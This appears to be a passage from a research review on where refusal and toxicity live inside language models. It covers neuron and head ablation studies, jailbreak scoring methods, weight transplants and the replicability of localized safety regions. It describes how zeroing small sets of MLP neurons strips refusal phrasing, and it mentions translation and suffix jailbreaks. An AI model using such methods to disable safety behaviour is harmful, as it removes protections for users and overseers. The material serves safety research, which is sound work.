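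*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusing harmful requests with declining questions the model cannot answer. Removing the heads tied to declining unanswerable questions usually shifted the internal signal for that behavior more than removing random heads did. Removing the heads common to both kinds of refusal had smaller and less consistent effects, so these heads do not look like a general refusal switch either.

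These failures are consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, who removed about 50 heads, chosen for each prompt by their contribution to the refusal direction. If dozens of heads each contribute to refusal, the refusal words may still have the highest logits after one or even 20 heads are removed. Similarly, in Llama-2, zeroing one head had little effect, while zeroing five chosen for each prompt had a larger one. A single head seemed to control refusal only when Zhou and colleagues made its attention uniform, and none of these later studies repeated that intervention.

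## Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B: what counts as a lost refusal

A model can stop using the words of a refusal and still not do what the user asked. In *Perturbation Probing*, three researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks removed 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B. Most of the model's answers to 520 harmful requests changed form, but the researchers counted only three as complying. Other studies judge refusal by stock phrases or by signals inside the model, and on those measures a change of wording can look like a loss of safety.

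### Scoring neurons by their effect on the first word

The researchers began with how the model chooses its first word. They averaged the logits of a few words that open refusals, such as "Sorry", and subtracted the average for words that open compliant answers, such as "Sure":

refusal gap = average logit of refusal words − average logit of compliance words

A positive gap predicts a refusal. In three model families, the sign correctly predicted whether the response would be a refusal for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts.

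The logits depend almost linearly on the final residual stream vector, so there is a fixed direction v along which the gap grows. An MLP neuron adds a_i d_i to the residual stream and therefore contributes a_i × (v · d_i) directly to the gap. To see which neurons respond to harmful content, the researchers swapped letters in the harmful keyword, as in "coutnerfeit" for "counterfeit". People can still read the word, but the model receives different tokens and is less likely to recognize it. A neuron's score combines the two factors:

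I_i = (v · d_i) × (a_i on the misspelled prompt − a_i on the original)

In the three-neuron layer from earlier, v is (1, 0), because only the first number pushes toward refusal. Suppose the misspelling makes the model treat the request as harmless, and neuron A's activation falls from 3 to 0. Its score is then 1 × (−3) = −3. Neuron B also pushes toward refusal, but it scores 0 because its activation doesn't change. Neuron C scores 0 because it has no effect on the gap. All three would have qualified under the score that Zhao and colleagues used.

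The score ignores any effect a neuron has through later layers, which may partly explain why the 50 neurons all lie in the last fifth of the network. It also depends on the chosen words. When the researchers used an entirely different refusal word, only 30% of the top neurons stayed the same.

### The gap shrinks but stays positive

Zeroing the 50 neurons reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them. Zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new prompts from HarmBench, zeroing the original 50 reduced the gap by 57%, so most of the effect carries over. Smaller sets transferred less well. Zeroing only the top ten reduced the gap by 56% in a comparison with other scoring methods, but by only 2% on the HarmBench prompts.

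The researchers also copied the 50 neurons' activations on harmful prompts into the model's runs on harmless ones. This reproduced 89.5% of the difference in the gap, and the model refused all six harmless prompts they tested. As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the copied activations reflect everything the network computed before them. The test therefore shows that these neurons can cause a refusal, but not that they determine when the model refuses.

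A 64% drop in the gap can leave the model's first word unchanged. A gap of 10, for example, would shrink to 3.6, and the refusal words would still lead. The gap also covers only the words on the researchers' two lists, so it doesn't show what an edited model is doing if the model begins with some other word.

A refusal and a compliant answer can start with the same word, as "I can't" and "I can" do. In another model from the study, removing neurons scored on the first word produced no compliant answers to 16 prompts, while removing neurons scored on a later word produced 14 by the researchers' count.

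The effect of removing 50 neurons also varied between model families. The gap fell by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers attribute the Gemma-2 result to an extra normalization step after each MLP, which they think shields the refusal signal. But they warn that the same step makes their standard score pick out the wrong neurons, so the unchanged gap is weak evidence that Gemma-2 has no such neurons.

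### Most answers changed and three complied

For the main behavioral test, the researchers gave the edited Qwen3-4B all 520 AdvBench prompts and sorted the answers into refusals, warnings, unclear cases and compliance. They report that the format changed in 80% of cases. The changes they list come to slightly less:

- 296 answers (57%) went from a standard refusal to a warning
- 96 (18%) became unclear
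- 3 (0.6%) complied, all with disclaimers
- 7 answers about suicide became firmer refusals

These add up to 402, or 77%.

The warnings resemble the refusals they replaced. In the paper's examples, the original model says it is unable to help, then says the act is illegal and unethical. The edited model leaves out the first statement and expands on the second. A keyword search for phrases such as "I'm unable to" would count this response as a successful attack, although the user gets no help either way.

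The edited model's compliance rate depends mostly on how the 96 unclear answers are classified. One example opens an article titled "The Climate Change Myth", and another begins a short story in reply to a request to glorify suicide. Both look like the start of compliance. If all 96 were compliant, the rate would be 19% (99 of 520) instead of 0.6%. However, the one compliant answer that the paper prints describes hacking voting systems as illegal and unethical, and most readers would probably call it a refusal.

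A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict the main one. The edited model wrote 60 tokens for each of the 16 original prompts. The unmodified model had refused 14 of these, and the researchers counted 12 of the 14 as flipped to compliance. That is 86%, compared with 0.6% on AdvBench for the same model with the same number of neurons removed. The prompts differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. More likely, the short test counted any answer without a standard refusal as compliance.

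The researchers conclude that safety training put a thin layer of refusal phrasing over a more robust habit of warning about harm, which the model learned in pretraining. The data fit the claim about refusal phrasing well. To support the claim about warnings, the researchers point out that the warnings survived the removal of 500 neurons. But they had chosen those neurons for their effect on the first word, so the test shows only that the warnings depend on something else, which safety training could also have produced.

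A blog post by Unit 42, the company's security research group, presents the finding more alarmingly. It repeats the 80% figure without mentioning that only three answers complied, describes refusal as a thin layer that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable, and recommends the company's own content filters. It also proposes a "safety fragility score", the share of the gap that still comes from the last layer. Across 13 models, this score predicted fairly well how far the gap would fall (R² = 0.81). But a fall in the gap is weak evidence of harmful answers, as the AdvBench test shows, so the score could rate a model as fragile even if it would still refuse in different words.

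### Fewer refusal phrases in Llama and Qwen

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, report a much larger loss of refusal. They score each MLP neuron by the difference between its average activation on harmful and on harmless prompts, measured at the last token of the prompt. After excluding neurons that are highly active on nearly every kind of text, they zero the top 0.1%. Unlike the score for Qwen3-4B, theirs does not measure what a neuron adds to the residual stream, so it can also select neurons that merely respond to the topic.

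They tested eight chat models with 1 to 72 billion weights on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench and counted refusals by keyword. In a second test, they used neurons found from a smaller set of prompts. The table shows refusal rates in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Main test, before | Main test, after | Second test, before | Second test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 | 34 | 43 | 20 |
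| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 34 | 89 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 | 18 | 73 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 58 | 93 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 2 | 83 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 8 | 66 | 5 |

Refusals fell in every model, while average accuracy on the general-knowledge exam MMLU stayed within one point of the original. The two "before" columns differ, although both describe unmodified models and should agree. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller set of prompts they used to find the neurons. But that can't explain it, because the choice of neurons to remove doesn't affect how often the unmodified model refuses. Something else must have differed between the tests, such as the prompt format or the keyword list, and in the smallest Llama it changed the refusal rate by almost as much as removing the neurons did.

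A judge model also graded the answers from 0 (refused) to 1 (fully compliant). The grades rose by an average of 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. If these are percentage points, they compare with average drops in keyword refusals of 54 points for Llama and 67 for Qwen. Most of the Llama answers that lost their refusal phrases therefore gained little that the judge model rated as harmful. They could be warnings like those from Qwen3-4B, or vague or evasive replies. The paper's measure of output quality can't show which, because it only checks for repeated word sequences, so a fluent answer that dodges the question passes.

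*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a comparable effect from one MLP neuron in models from the same two families.

### A pathway measured inside the model

*From Detection to Refusal*, by researchers at the University of California San Diego, proposes a path from attention heads that detect harmful words, through MLP "safety neurons", to heads that write the refusal. Its main experiments measure how much the refusal heads contribute along a refusal direction, rather than counting refusals. This direction is like the one Huang and colleagues used, but it was computed while the model was writing its answers.

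They chose the safety neurons by how strongly each one writes along this direction. Zeroing up to 3% of the MLP neurons, highest scores first, sharply reduced the refusal heads' contribution, and the reduction was larger than from zeroing up to 5% of the attention heads. Random removals had little effect. The patching experiment described earlier swapped only the detection heads' outputs, so the only evidence that the neurons carry the signal onward comes from zeroing.

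The signal appears to track harm, not just difficulty. In three models, the refusal heads contributed 1.6 to 2.7 times as much on harmful prompts as on harmless prompts written to look harmful. They contributed least on hard mathematics problems.

It is less clear whether this signal predicts behavior. In the patching experiment, putting the detection heads' neutral output into harmful prompts closed only 0.7% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, far less than in the other five models. Yet when the researchers removed the top 1% of all three kinds of component and attacked the models with optimized suffixes, Llama-3's share of safe answers fell the most, from 75% to 2%. Llama-2's fell only from 54% to 40%. The two tests removed different things, so their results don't strictly conflict, but someone who had seen only the internal measurements would have expected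 Llama-3 to be among the least affected.

### One answer, several verdicts

Suppose a user asks an edited model for an email from a fake charity, and the model replies: "Fake charity appeals are fraud, and people go to prison for them. Most of them mention a recent disaster." The table shows how common measures would probably score this reply and a string of repeated, meaningless words.

| Measure | What it checks | The warning | Meaningless text |
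|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | Stock phrases in the answer | Refusal lost | Refusal lost |
| First-token logits | Scores of a few possible opening words | Refusal weaker, but kept if the gap is positive | Either, depending on the gap |
| Judge of refusal | Whether the answer declines the request | Probably a refusal | Unpredictable |
| Judge of harm | Whether the answer is harmful | Safe | Safe |
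| Harmfulness rubric | Refusal, detail and credibility | 0, or a low score | 0 |
| Internal projection | A vector inside the model | A weaker or stronger signal, with no verdict | The same |

The rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

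score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the judge treats the charity reply as a refusal, the score is 0. If it doesn't, and rates the reply 2 on both scales, each rating becomes 0.25 and so does the score. Herring and colleagues name this rubric as their source but describe their judge as rating harmfulness, deception and dangerousness, so their scores may not be comparable with those from other studies.

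### How often the measures are wrong

Souly and colleagues compared several automatic measures with human ratings of 1,361 answers, most of them to jailbreak prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average and the rubric by 0.01. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking), because methods that suppress refusals often make the model less capable. Removing components could easily reduce capability too.

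Keyword matching and a judge can give extremely different success rates. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight kinds of jailbreak on three models. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded in 96% of cases when scored by keyword, but in 2.7% when scored by a judge using the StrongREJECT criteria. They read 50 of one model's answers to these requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Across all eight methods, the average success rate was 68% by keyword and 27% by the judge.

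These figures come from attacks on intact models, and keyword matching may do better elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that it agreed well with human judgments of unmodified Llama-2. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) covers models edited to refuse less, and reports that keyword and judge counts agreed on average but differed by a mean of 7 percentage points per model. An error of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two methods with similar results.

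Broken text is a particular problem when researchers remove parts of a model. When Kwon removed attention at the start of a small Qwen model, keyword refusals fell to zero, but Kwon found that the model had collapsed and wasn't complying with anything. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a refusal screen that counts even an empty answer as a non-refusal, and warns that the screen doesn't establish harmful compliance. Broken text can also be counted as a refusal. When Herring and colleagues steered whole layers of Qwen2.5-72B instead of single neurons, its text became highly repetitive, and their keyword classifier recorded a 98% refusal rate.

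Judge models avoid some of these mistakes and make others. A human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the judge WildGuard often labeled real refusals as compliance but seldom labeled compliance as refusal, which would exaggerate the loss of refusal after an edit. In *From Detection to Refusal*, a human annotator and two judge models rated the same 100 answers, some from the original models and some from versions with strengthened safety components. The human rated 68% of the original models' answers as safe and 94% of the strengthened versions' answers. Claude's figures were similar, at 70% and 96%, but Llama Guard's were 63% and 78%, an improvement over 40% smaller than the human found.

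*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. This result is less worrying for removal studies, because the sample included only answers that another judge had already labeled harmful, which leaves out plain refusals that are easy to classify. The study's labelers also counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would never work. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, vague or unconvincing instructions would score low. An edited model that tries to help but can no longer do it well would therefore count as unsafe under the study's standard and nearly harmless under StrongREJECT.

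## Comparing models before and after safety training

Removing parts of a finished chat model can show which parts its refusals depend on, but many of those parts may have worked the same way before safety training. To find out what the training changed, researchers compare the model with its earlier version. One study made this comparison for a model trained to write less toxic text, and its first author later helped revise the resulting explanation. Another study moved weights from aligned models into unaligned ones to see which weights transfer refusal.

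### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million weights. The model has no chat training and does not refuse anything, so they measured safety by how toxic its text was. They gave it 1,199 openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations, and an automatic detector scored the toxicity of what it wrote from 0 to 1.

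To find the neurons responsible, they trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. The probe gives a direction t for toxicity in the residual stream. They then picked the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors d_i were closest in direction to t. Many of these vectors promote insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305.

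DPO training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the toxicity score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the weights. The toxic neurons kept practically the same output vectors, but their activations fell. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to an offset in the residual stream, which then activates the toxic neurons less strongly. On this account, DPO leaves the model's ability to write toxic text in place but bypasses it.

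As a check, they amplified the incoming weights of seven toxic neurons in the trained model, and toxicity returned to 0.458. This is good evidence that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but much weaker evidence that DPO worked by reducing their activation, because seven strongly amplified neurons could outweigh any other changes from training.

### How much of the drop the toxic neurons explain

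A more direct test is to set the toxic neurons in the original GPT-2 to the activations they have after DPO. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) found that this lowered toxicity only from 0.453 to 0.404, a fifth of the reduction that DPO achieved. Setting the activations to zero did no better.

They also used the probe to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the change:

Δ_i = (a_i d_i before DPO − a_i d_i after DPO) · t / ‖t‖

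A positive Δ_i means that after training the neuron pushes the residual stream less toward toxicity, or more away from it. Toxic neurons whose positive activations fell accounted for 4.9% of the total reduction. This is lower than the one-fifth found by patching, probably in part because the formula counts only a neuron's direct contribution, while patching also includes its effects on later layers.

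The final version of the study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, appeared in November 2025 with Lee as a coauthor. It covers four models, uses a different toxicity detector, and computes the share by patching alone:

share = (toxicity before DPO − toxicity with the patch) / (toxicity before DPO − toxicity after DPO)

For the 256 neurons closest to the probe in GPT-2, this gives (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210), or 24%. The table shows this share for several sets of neurons. The last four rows add one group at a time.

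| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic neurons that promote toxic words (3 to 59) | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 256 neurons closest to the probe | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Group 1: toxic output vector, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus group 2: anti-toxic vector, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus group 3: toxic vector, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
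| Plus group 4: anti-toxic vector, positive activation | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

A neuron whose output vector is "anti-toxic", meaning it points away from t, reduces toxicity when its activation rises, while a neuron with a toxic vector reduces it when its activation falls. Activations in these models can also be slightly negative, which reverses the direction of a neuron's push, so there are four groups of neurons instead of two. In the 2024 calculation for GPT-2, 69.1% of the reduction came from neurons that had been pushing toward toxicity and did so less after training, and the other 30.9% came from neurons that had been pushing away from it and did so more.

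So the original explanation accounts for at most about a quarter of the effect, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. The individual shares are rough estimates because the patch holds each neuron at its average over all prompts and tokens. In Mistral, for instance, group 1 contains about 70,000 neurons, yet patching them had less effect than patching the 256 neurons.

The four neuron groups' ability to match DPO's effect is weak evidence for the revised explanation that DPO works through them. Together, the groups contain every neuron that moved away from toxicity, which is 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, while the rest moved toward it. Even random changes would move about half the neurons each way, and copying only the changes away from toxicity should then reduce it. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between a neuron's change in activation and how closely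 its output vector matches the probe. A useful control would train the model on something unrelated to toxicity and select the neurons that moved away from toxicity in the same way.

These findings don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who patched the 20,000 neurons whose activations changed most. There are at most 256 toxic neurons, selected by their output vectors.

### Transplanting weights

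All these patches copy activations, so a component can look decisive just because it amplifies a signal from earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, which then computes its own activations.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did the same for refusal. They used two pairs of models:

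- RealSafe-R1-7B and the model it was trained from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The safety training used about 15,000 examples, a third of them jailbreak prompts.
- A version of Llama-3.1-8B that an independent developer had tuned on a public safety dataset, paired with Llama-3.1-8B.

Three of their four benchmarks measure refusal of harmful requests: AdvBench, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest also contain matching harmless requests. The fourth benchmark, OR-Bench, contains only harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. From each harmful set, they kept up to 30 prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered, so the unaligned model starts near 0 refusals and the aligned model near 30. They read all the answers themselves and counted only explicit refusals on grounds of harm or ethics.

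| Unaligned model | Weights transplanted | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. In a larger test of the DeepSeek pair with 100 prompts, the MLP weights transferred 61 refusals and the attention weights 8. The MLP weights also transferred more mistaken refusals. In the same test, the MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, selected because the aligned model had refused them, while the attention hybrid refused 2.

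The MLP layers' advantage may come partly from their size. They hold about four times as many weights as the attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the DeepSeek model. The experiment shows that the MLP layers as a whole carry more of the transferable refusal, but not that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, reach a similar conclusion without moving any weights. They compared 18 base models with their instruct versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each layer, they measured how much the attention and MLP outputs raised the scores of refusal words on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. The MLP contribution grew in all 18 pairs and the attention contribution in 12. Probes could already detect harmful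 prompts in the base models, and the extra training did not systematically improve detection.

The two studies point to different depths in the network. Weng and colleagues found that the last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64% of the positive MLP contribution after training, up from 23% before. Zong and colleagues got the most refusals from a block about a third of the way through. Both could be right if the middle layers learn to send a signal that the late layers turn into refusal words. Weng and colleagues' measure would mostly miss the first step because it only registers signals that already favor particular words.

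### Blocks that work only in combination

To find that block, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and transplanted them one at a time. In the Llama pair, the eight blocks produced a total of 1 refusal on AdvBench when transplanted separately and 17 when transplanted together. In the DeepSeek pair, the seven blocks produced a total of 47 refusals when transplanted separately and 27 when transplanted together. The blocks' effects were therefore not additive in either pair.

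They then started from the unaligned model and kept adding whichever block raised refusals most. In five of the six searches, at least one added block lowered the number of refusals. In the DeepSeek pair, for instance, refusals on TwinPrompt fell from 24 with six blocks to 19 with all seven. In the Llama pair, refusals on SGXSTest fell from 8 to 4 when they added the seventh of eight blocks.

These drops are less certain than the failure of additivity, because the models choose their words partly at random. In the OR-Bench test, Zong and colleagues added the DeepSeek pair's blocks in three different orders, which all produce the same model once every block is in place. That model refused 3 of the 30 prompts after two of the orders and 6 after the other. In the larger test, the last block lowered refusals only from 64 to 61 out of 100.

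The same caution applies to the block that came first in all six searches. It led by one refusal in four of them and tied with other blocks in the other two, where the number of other safe answers broke the tie. Its first place in every search is better evidence than any single margin, and it also came first in the larger test, with 13 refusals to the runner-up's 11.

An example with invented numbers shows how non-additive effects can affect a ranking of components. Suppose there are three blocks and 30 harmful prompts.

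| Aligned blocks | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 4 | 15 |

When each block is tested alone, the ranking is A, B, C. Keeping the top two, A and B, gives 9 refusals, while keeping A and C gives 20. Removing one block at a time from the full set produces a different ranking. Refusals fall from 15 to 4 without A and to 9 without C, but rise to 20 without B. B is therefore the second most useful block in the first test and harmful in the second. Both rankings are correct, because a block's effect depends on which other blocks are present.

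Most methods described so far score components one at a time and keep those with the highest scores, so they can miss a component like C. The greedy search in Sahara is a partial exception.

The toxicity results for Llama-3.1-8B may show the same thing. Measured by projection, the four groups contribute about equally to the drop in toxicity, but adding them in turn closed 3%, 9%, 29% and 44% of the gap. The last group may look the most important only because the other three had already been added.

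### Weights from two models in one network

Transplanting weights from an aligned model into an unaligned one can separate what safety training changed from what was already there, which ablation in a single model cannot do. In the earlier three-neuron layer, for example, zeroing neuron B ends the refusal, but transplanting its weights would do nothing if safety training had never altered them. If transplanted MLP weights make an unaligned model refuse, they must contain at least part of what the training added. Transplanting weights also doesn't require running the aligned model alongside the unaligned one, which Chen and colleagues had to do to copy activations.

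This reasoning requires that the two models differ only in their safety training. The DeepSeek pair nearly meets this requirement. For the other pair, the paper describes the aligned model as tuned from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B but names plain Llama-3.1-8B as the unaligned model. If that means the pretrained version, the transplanted weights also include all the changes Meta made to turn it into a chat model.

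The main weakness of the method is that the mixed weights may not work together. Suppose safety training changes an attention head so that it writes a new signal on harmful prompts, and an MLP neuron so that it turns this signal into a refusal. Transplanting only the head or only the neuron into the unaligned model would do nothing, because the refusal requires both. The low scores of the attention hybrids therefore don't show that the changes to attention were unimportant. Some of the drops after adding a block could also come from a mismatch between neighboring layers. A test of the hybrids' general ability would reveal such damage, but Zong and colleagues don't report one.

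Transplants in the opposite direction, from the unaligned model into the aligned one, would test whether refusal depends on the changes to the MLP. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction between directions for copied activations. Zhou and colleagues swapped the base model's attention into the aligned model in Llama-2, and refusal largely survived. Zong and colleagues did not swap the unaligned model's MLP weights into the aligned model to see whether it still refuses.

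## The 2026 replication test: do different prompts find the same region?

Most of the studies so far searched for safety components with one set of harmful prompts. If those components are the model's safety mechanism, a different set should lead to the same ones. Li and colleagues tested this for four localization methods, using ten sets of prompts for each. They released the study in February 2026 and presented it in July at ACL, a major conference on language technology.

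### Reliability, locality and convergent identifiability

Li and colleagues require the first two properties listed at the start, which they call reliability (changing the region changes how the model handles harmful requests) and locality (other abilities stay intact). They also require convergent identifiability, meaning that different identification datasets should lead to the same region, even if they cover different kinds of harm.

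Convergent identifiability means little without the other two. For example, a method that picked the model's largest weights would select the same ones for any set of prompts, but this would reveal nothing about safety.

The requirement also assumes that a model has one mechanism for all kinds of harm. A model could refuse requests about drugs and requests about fraud through partly separate components. Datasets on the two subjects would then correctly lead to different regions, even though each set of components might pass the tests of reliability and locality.

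### Four methods at four scales

Two of the methods have come up already. One is the scoring of single weights by SNIP or Wanda, as Wei and colleagues did it. Another is the search for rows and columns by Zhao and colleagues, which Li and colleagues call "SafeNeuron". (An unrelated 2026 method for training safer models has the same name.)

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, worked with LoRA matrices. The add-on to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. NLSR is a repair method for models whose refusals have weakened after a customer fine-tuned them. It begins by building an extra-safe reference model. If W₀ stands for the LoRA weights after supervised fine-tuning and Wₐ for those after preference training, the reference weights are

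Wₑ = Wₐ + β (Wₐ − W₀)

which continues in the direction that preference training took. With β = 0.9, a weight that went from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.39. NLSR then keeps the main directions of each layer's output on safety data, much as ActSVD does, and marks the largest 20% of the resulting weights as the safety region. To repair a fine-tuned model, it copies the marked weights from the reference model into the layers where they have changed most.

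Yi and colleagues checked whether different scoring methods find the same region. They located the region with SNIP, with Wanda and with their own score, and found an overlap above 0.6 in every layer. Each region covered about 30% of the LoRA weights, so two random regions would have an overlap of about 0.3. The three scores therefore agree fairly well on the same data, but the test doesn't show whether the same region would be found with different data.

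The fourth method selects whole layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a few consecutive layers in the middle of a model are crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. The method works quite differently from the other three, and Li and colleagues could not find any region with it.

### Ten datasets, mostly from one source

For each of the three scoring methods, Li and colleagues used the dataset from the original paper and sampled nine more of the same size. The datasets had 128 examples each for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for rows and columns, and 2,000 for NLSR. The new datasets all came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public collection of questions and answers labeled by type and severity of harm, so the test mostly compares repeated samples from one source. NLSR's original dataset also came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so only the other two methods' comparisons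 include a dataset from another source, and each includes just one.

The researchers kept each method's original settings, tried several more cutoffs for SNIP and Wanda, and added a Qwen2.5 model to each group. They then measured the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of components found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. They also used harmless instructions to locate a utility region by the same method. They subtracted this region from each of the ten safety regions and measured the IoU again.

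| Method | Unit | IoU of ten regions | IoU after subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, four models | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, four models | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues' search, four models | Row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | LoRA weight | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA weight | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | LoRA weight | 0.01 | 0.001 |

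Li and colleagues call the overlap low to moderate and conclude that the methods pick up patterns specific to each dataset instead of a universal safety mechanism.

Wanda's higher figures are no reason to prefer it, because its scores can change between datasets only through the sizes of the inputs, while SNIP's can change through a separate gradient for every weight.

The 0.01 overlap for Mistral may have more to do with LoRA than with safety. Many different pairs of B and A have the same product. For example, swapping two rows of A and the matching two columns of B doesn't change the model's behavior, but it moves the marked weights. If each dataset had its own newly trained LoRA matrices, two runs could learn nearly the same change and still show little overlap. Comparing the products BA would avoid this problem.

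### How low is an IoU of 0.29?

For the top 1% of weights by SNIP score in Llama-2-7B-chat, the ten regions had an IoU of 0.29, far higher than chance would produce. Two random regions of 1% would share about 0.01% of the weights and together cover about 1.99%, so their IoU would be about 0.005. Ten random regions of this size would almost certainly have no weight in common, even in a model with 7 billion weights.

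An IoU of ten regions is also much harsher than an IoU of two, because a single dataset that misses a component removes it from the intersection, and a single dataset that adds one enlarges the union. Suppose n regions of equal size have a common core that makes up a share c of each. The union is smallest when the regions are nearly identical and largest when nothing outside the core overlaps. It follows that

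IoU ≤ c ≤ n × IoU / (1 + (n − 1) × IoU)

If the regions differ in size, the formula gives the core's share of an average-sized region. With n = 10 and an IoU of 0.29, the core could be from 29% to 80% of each region. For Wanda's best IoU of 0.72, the range is 72% to 96%, and for NLSR on Mistral it is 1% to 9%.

Ten datasets can produce regions with "low overlap" even if each region is 93% correct, provided that the errors are independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's true safety region has 1,000 weights, and that each dataset leads to a random 930 of them plus 70 wrong ones that no other dataset selects. On average, about 484 of the true weights appear in all ten regions, and the union contains 1,700 weights, so the IoU across all ten is 0.28. Any two of these regions have an IoU of about 0.76.

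Li and colleagues' results suggest that the errors are not independent. They added one dataset at a time and tracked how the IoU fell for the rows and columns of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after subtracting utility. When they began with the original dataset, the curve seemed to level off, and the last of the nine new samples lowered the IoU by only 3.3%. When they added the original dataset last, it lowered the IoU by 23.7%. If the errors were independent and the final IoU were 0.19, any dataset added last should lower it by about 14%. Samples from the same source apparently tend to miss the same components, while a sample from another source misses different ones.

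Most of the disagreement was already present among the nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF before the outsider was added. If adding it lowered the IoU by 23.7% to 0.19, those nine had an IoU of about 0.25 among themselves. Yet each sample had 200 questions from the same collection, and their average meanings were almost identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

The overlap looks somewhat better when regions are compared two at a time. Every pair that included the original dataset had an IoU at least 0.10 lower than every pair that didn't. No pair can have a lower IoU than all ten regions together, which is 0.19, so any two regions from the nine new samples must have an IoU of at least 0.29 and share at least 45% of an average region. By the formula above, the core shared by all ten regions could be anywhere from 19% to 70% of an average region.

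The flattening of the first curve also affects how to interpret the plateau that Zhao and colleagues took as a sign that 200 queries were enough. If the extra queries come from the same source, a plateau shows only that adding more of them no longer changes the region the method finds for that source.

### What all ten regions have in common

The size of the fall in IoU after the subtraction sets a minimum for how much of the common core also scores high on harmless instructions. Let J be the IoU before the subtraction and J′ the IoU after it. Suppose that the subtraction removes a share a of the core and a share b of everything else in the union. Then

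J′ / (1 − J′) = J / (1 − J) × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

For rows and columns in Llama-2-7B-chat, the IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16. The left side is 0.19 and J / (1 − J) is 1.63, so the last factor is about 0.12. Since b cannot be negative, a must be at least 0.88.

So at least 88% of the neurons identified with all ten datasets also scored high on harmless instructions. The same calculation gives minimums of 82% to 85% in the other three models, and 86% to 88% for NLSR in Llama-3 and Qwen. For single weights in the two Llama-2 models, the minimum is about 65% to 78% with Wanda and 39% to 56% with SNIP, depending on the cutoffs.

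The raw IoU of around 0.6 for rows and columns therefore overstates how well the datasets agree on safety, because the overlap consists overwhelmingly of components that the method would also have found without harmful prompts. The components that might be specific to safety vary the most from one dataset to another.

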